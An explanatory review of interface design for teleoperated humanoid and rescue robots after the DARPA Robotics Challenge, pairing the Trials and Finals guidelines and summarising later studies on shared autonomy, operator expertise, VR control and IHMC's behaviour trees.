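The Trials paper ended with six guidelines for designing interfaces to humanoid robots. For the Finals, DARPA chose a company, Boston Engineering, to lead the independent researchers. Boston Engineering's *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Guidelines and Best Practices* lists six topics from that evaluation, but the explanations are in a separate report. The table pairs the two lists by subject and gives examples of what each pair might change.

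| Trials guideline | Finals topic | A possible change to an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Increase sensor fusion | Multiply and divide sensor fusion | Several combined displays, each with a viewpoint that suits a particular job |
| Decrease operator input | Balance operator and robot responsibility | The operator marks the valve and approves a plan, and software works out the arm movement |
| Don't separate the robot into legs and arms | Separate mobility and manipulation tasks with similar control methods | Depends on how one reads the Finals topic |
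| Plan for low bandwidth | Maintain situation awareness using minimal bandwidth | Joint positions and small images arrive constantly, and full scans arrive when the link allows |
| Decrease the number of operators | Minimize the number of operators | Automatic warnings replace the colleague who watches the motor temperatures |
| Design for the users | Design holistically | Engineers plan the robot, its software, the screens and the crew's jobs together |

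The advice on bandwidth and crew size hardly changed. Operators can act only on data they have received, so an interface has to send the most useful data first. Each additional operator needs to know what the others are doing, which favors smaller crews, although the Trials data gave only modest support for them.

The last pair is a looser match. The Finals topics don't explicitly mention users. At both contests the robots' developers operated them, whereas a fire service would give the controls to people who had never seen the software. Designing holistically presumably means considering how each choice affects the rest of the system. For example, a two-handed way of using a drill is a poor choice for a robot whose forearms often break.

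### From less input to a better balance

"Decrease operator input" is easy to apply because a designer can count clicks. But some input is valuable, and the recommendation doesn't include a stopping point. An interface that had kept MIT's operators from interrupting the automatic sequences at the Finals would have needed less input and performed worse. "Balance" allows a designer to return work to the operator, but it's harder to apply because the designer has to decide how much work to return.

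The advice on sensor fusion also became more balanced. A single display that combines all the data can become cluttered, and it shows the scene from only one place. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes the two views that the runner-up, IHMC, used instead at the Finals. One showed the scene from the robot's head camera, with virtual objects drawn over the image. The other showed the robot from outside, from a viewpoint the operator could move. Both combined several kinds of data. An operator could use the camera view to line up a virtual valve with the real one and the outside view to judge how far the hand was from the rim.

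### Should an interface separate legs from arms?

The Trials advice not to separate the robot into legs and arms reflects how a humanoid's limbs affect one another. Reaching for a valve may require a step or a crouch, and moving an arm shifts the robot's balance. IHMC's robot, for example, fell after squatting at the valve. An interface that treated the valve as a job for the arms alone could easily have hidden the danger to the legs.

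The Finals topic, "Separating mobility and manipulation tasks with similar control methods", seems to contradict the Trials guideline. It may mean that the tasks should be separate but their controls should be similar. Walking and reaching might each have their own screen, or even their own operator, but operators would control both by placing a marker, previewing the movement and approving it. This reading is compatible with the Trials guideline because the software would still plan for the whole body.

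Another reading is that tasks with similar controls need clear separation because operators might confuse them, for example by moving a hand when they meant to move a foot. Or the Finals may have changed the researchers' minds. The nine-word heading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Who should choose the next movement?

The contests could not test these recommendations one at a time. In *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020) had 12 participants each work alone with the same two-armed robot, which they could not see directly. Six had operated MIT's robot during the DARPA challenge. The other six had expertise in bomb disposal, including three professionals.

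The participants moved a cylinder into a container, held a box steady while pulling a cylinder out of it, and opened a cabinet to press a button inside. They did each task twice with each of four interfaces, for 288 runs in total. With two of the interfaces, the operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms by hand, and the robot copied the movements. The other two used Director, the interface MIT had built for the Finals.

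| Interface | What the operator did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Replica with cameras | Moved the replica arms while watching four camera views | No significant difference from Director with suggestions |
| Replica with cameras and 3D view | Did the same, with a live 3D scan as well | Slower than with cameras alone |
| Director with manual goals | Placed virtual hands where the robot's hands should go, then approved the software's plan | Slowest on every task |
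| Director with suggestions | Asked the software for its next suggested movement, then approved or rejected it | Faster than manual goals on every task |

The comparison between the two versions of Director is the most useful evidence for assessing the Trials guideline on operator input. Both versions had the same screen and motion planner, but they differed in whether the operator or the software chose the goal. Letting the software choose saved time, reduced collisions and lowered the operators' reported workload. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between eight teams' interfaces and their scores.

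However, the replica arms were faster than manual goals even though they required constant input, so the type of input matters as well as the amount. Moving an arm is natural for a person, but positioning a virtual hand in three dimensions on a flat screen is laborious. Suggestions were as fast as the replica arms and led to fewer collisions.

Suggestions also seemed to help people who were new to this kind of interface. With manual goals, the bomb-disposal group took about 1.7 times as long as the former MIT operators. With suggestions, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues call this a "performance equalizer", which is a bit strong because, with only six people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The software had learned each task beforehand from a human demonstration, so an unfamiliar task would leave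 more of the work to the operator.

The results for the 3D view complicate the advice on sensor fusion. Operators using the replica arms said the view was very informative, but it slowed them down and did not make them significantly more accurate. The researchers suspected that adjusting the view while holding the replica was too difficult. The 3D scan also appeared alongside the camera images, so operators still had to combine the two mentally, and the experiment tested an extra display more than fusion. It suggests that several viewpoints are useful only if the operator can change them easily. NimbRo Rescue had another crew member adjust the view.

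The robot in this experiment didn't walk, and its cameras sent 15 frames a second, so the results provide little evidence about controlling legs and arms separately or working over a poor network connection.

### How much does a person add to a capable robot?

By the early 2020s, some robots could explore on their own, so researchers could compare shared control with almost no human control. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using tracked and four-legged robots built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. They first analysed four one-hour cave missions and found that operators teleoperated the robots only 3.6% of the time. They then ran 12 half-hour missions in which three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor.

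Two experts, each with about 100 previous runs, took part. In half of the 12 missions, the operator could direct the robots. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only checked the objects they reported. The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could direct the robots, and 81 when the robots explored by themselves.

Most of this gap came from one pair of missions. The autonomous results in the mission tables add up to 79, which makes the gap 11 objects. The published total of 81 appears to include two objects that an operator confirmed after time had run out. Seven of the 11 come from the pair in which an obstacle had narrowed a passage. The autonomous robots got stuck there and found seven objects, while an operator got the robots through on the matching run and found 14. Three of the other five pairs were ties.

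In these missions, a human operator helped most when the robots got stuck and much of the time made little difference to the score. This supports the Finals advice to balance responsibility. Operators spent about 70% of mission time in a mode where they set priorities or assigned tasks and the robots did the rest. They teleoperated very little, although Robinson and colleagues give the share as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another.

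Both experts reported more mental demand and effort when they could intervene than when the robots ran autonomously. They also took longer to look at the robots' reports, with an average delay of 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds. Part of that difference may come from the order of the runs, because the autonomous run always came second on the same course, when the operator had already seen the objects. One operator also recalled an earlier cave run in which people had taken over unnecessarily and caused robots to roll over.

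This study and the manipulation experiment show that one person can do the job with enough automation, but neither compared one operator with several, so they don't show whether a second person would help.

### Operators who did not build the robot

Yanco's earlier comparison of developers with a fire chief showed why the choice of operator matters. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of expertise in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, using 27 participants and a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven participants were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced.

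Each person watched the same four recorded explorations. In each, the robot eventually ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. Participants could intervene once by placing a marker for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

Novices intervened earlier than the other groups, often before the robot had a chance to solve the problem itself. Their help did not produce a statistically significant increase in the area the robot explored compared with when it worked alone. The more knowledgeable groups improved on the robot's performance overall. Even so, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2, though only 19 people answered that question.

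Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Such requests would be a practical way to design for users who don't know how a robot usually behaves. A robot could send one automatically after ten seconds without moving. But in one scenario, the robot kept moving and chose a tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. A simple timer would not have detected that mistake, and only a few participants noticed it.

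The evidence is preliminary. The experienced group was very small, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four attempts as coming from different people, which can make differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues also note that allowing only one intervention per exploration limited operators. A novice with a real robot could see that an instruction had failed and try another.

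### Keeping the joint sliders

Yanco's laboratory later built a virtual reality interface for Valkyrie, a humanoid robot made by NASA. Allspaw, LeMasurier and Yanco (2021), in *Implementing Virtual Reality for Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot*, wanted the operator to be able to do everything without taking off the headset. Virtual reality is appealing for this kind of robot because a keyboard, mouse or joystick may not be enough for close control of such a complex body, as Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023) point out in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*.

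To make the robot walk, the operator points at a place on the virtual floor. Software plans the footsteps and displays them as markers, which the operator can move before approving the plan. In the laboratory's first version, an operator who disliked a plan could only reject it and ask for another. The researchers made the footsteps editable partly because several teams at the DARPA challenge had found this necessary.

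The arms have a wider range of controls. The robot can copy the operator's hand movements directly, or the operator can drag a virtual hand to a new position and check the plan before the robot moves. If neither works, the operator can turn a single joint of the virtual robot or adjust it with a slider. Every team at the Trials could control joints individually, and Allspaw and colleagues kept this option for cases where the software can't find a suitable movement.

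This fits the later idea of balance, though it looks like a step back from the advice to decrease operator input. The operator gives high-level commands when the software can carry them out and takes over the details when it can't. The design also fits one reading of the advice on mobility and manipulation. Walking and reaching have separate controls, but in both cases the operator can drag a marker or a virtual hand and approve the result.

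The interface combines the robot's model, a 3D scan and the planned footsteps in one virtual scene. Camera images appear on virtual tablets that the operator can place anywhere, and a virtual wristwatch can show the robot's status or an overhead map. The researchers noticed that too much information fixed in the operator's view was distracting, so they made some of it appear only when needed. They planned to compare the interface with a conventional screen modelled on those from the DARPA challenge. The 2021 paper describes the design but has no results from that comparison, so it shows how the laboratory applied its experience but not whether this helped operators.

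### What IHMC changed after the Finals

In its later work, IHMC kept moving responsibility from the operator to the robot. Calvert, who joined the team before the Finals and helped develop its software over the following decade, recalls that lining up virtual objects by hand slowed the team's runs at the Finals because the operator had to wait through several communications blackouts. Relying on a person to find the valve therefore made the team more dependent on the communications link.

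From about 2016, IHMC wrote automatic behaviours in which the Atlas robot used its own sensors to find objects. Atlas needed less input during a run and could open a door and walk through it, although this took several minutes. Engineers had written the positions of its hands and feet directly into the program, so even a small adjustment meant changing the code.

The team later developed behaviours that an operator could edit while the software was running. The current system arranges actions and checks in a **behaviour tree**, a branching plan of what the robot does next and how it responds if a step fails. The tree runs on the robot, and the operator's screen shows an up-to-date copy. An engineer can change where the robot places its hand, or add a check for a missed grasp, without rewriting the program.

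By 2026, IHMC's robot Alex could go through doors automatically in tens of seconds. In the DARPA challenge era, the WPI-CMU team had reported times of 7 minutes 40 seconds for a push door and 9 minutes 23 seconds for a pull door with its Atlas. Better automation explains only part of the improvement, since Alex is a newer robot and Calvert blames some of the earlier slowness on Atlas's limited speed. People were still involved, but much of their work moved from controlling each run to preparing and correcting the robot's behaviour.

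Machine learning is another way to automate the same job. Calvert discusses DoorMan, a 2025 system that learned to open doors in simulation and then controlled a real humanoid using ordinary camera images. It succeeded 83% of the time and took 15.4 seconds on average, faster than expert teleoperators using the same underlying controller. This is direct evidence that automation can outperform skilled human control of a humanoid, at least on a task the system has trained on.

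But DoorMan ran on a desktop computer outside the robot, so it needed a working connection to the robot throughout. Changing its behaviour meant retraining it in simulation, whereas an IHMC operator can edit a single step. Calvert, who built the IHMC system, naturally emphasizes this advantage. It would matter most at a disaster site, where a door might be jammed or have an unfamiliar handle and the operator would need to adapt the robot's behaviour on the spot.
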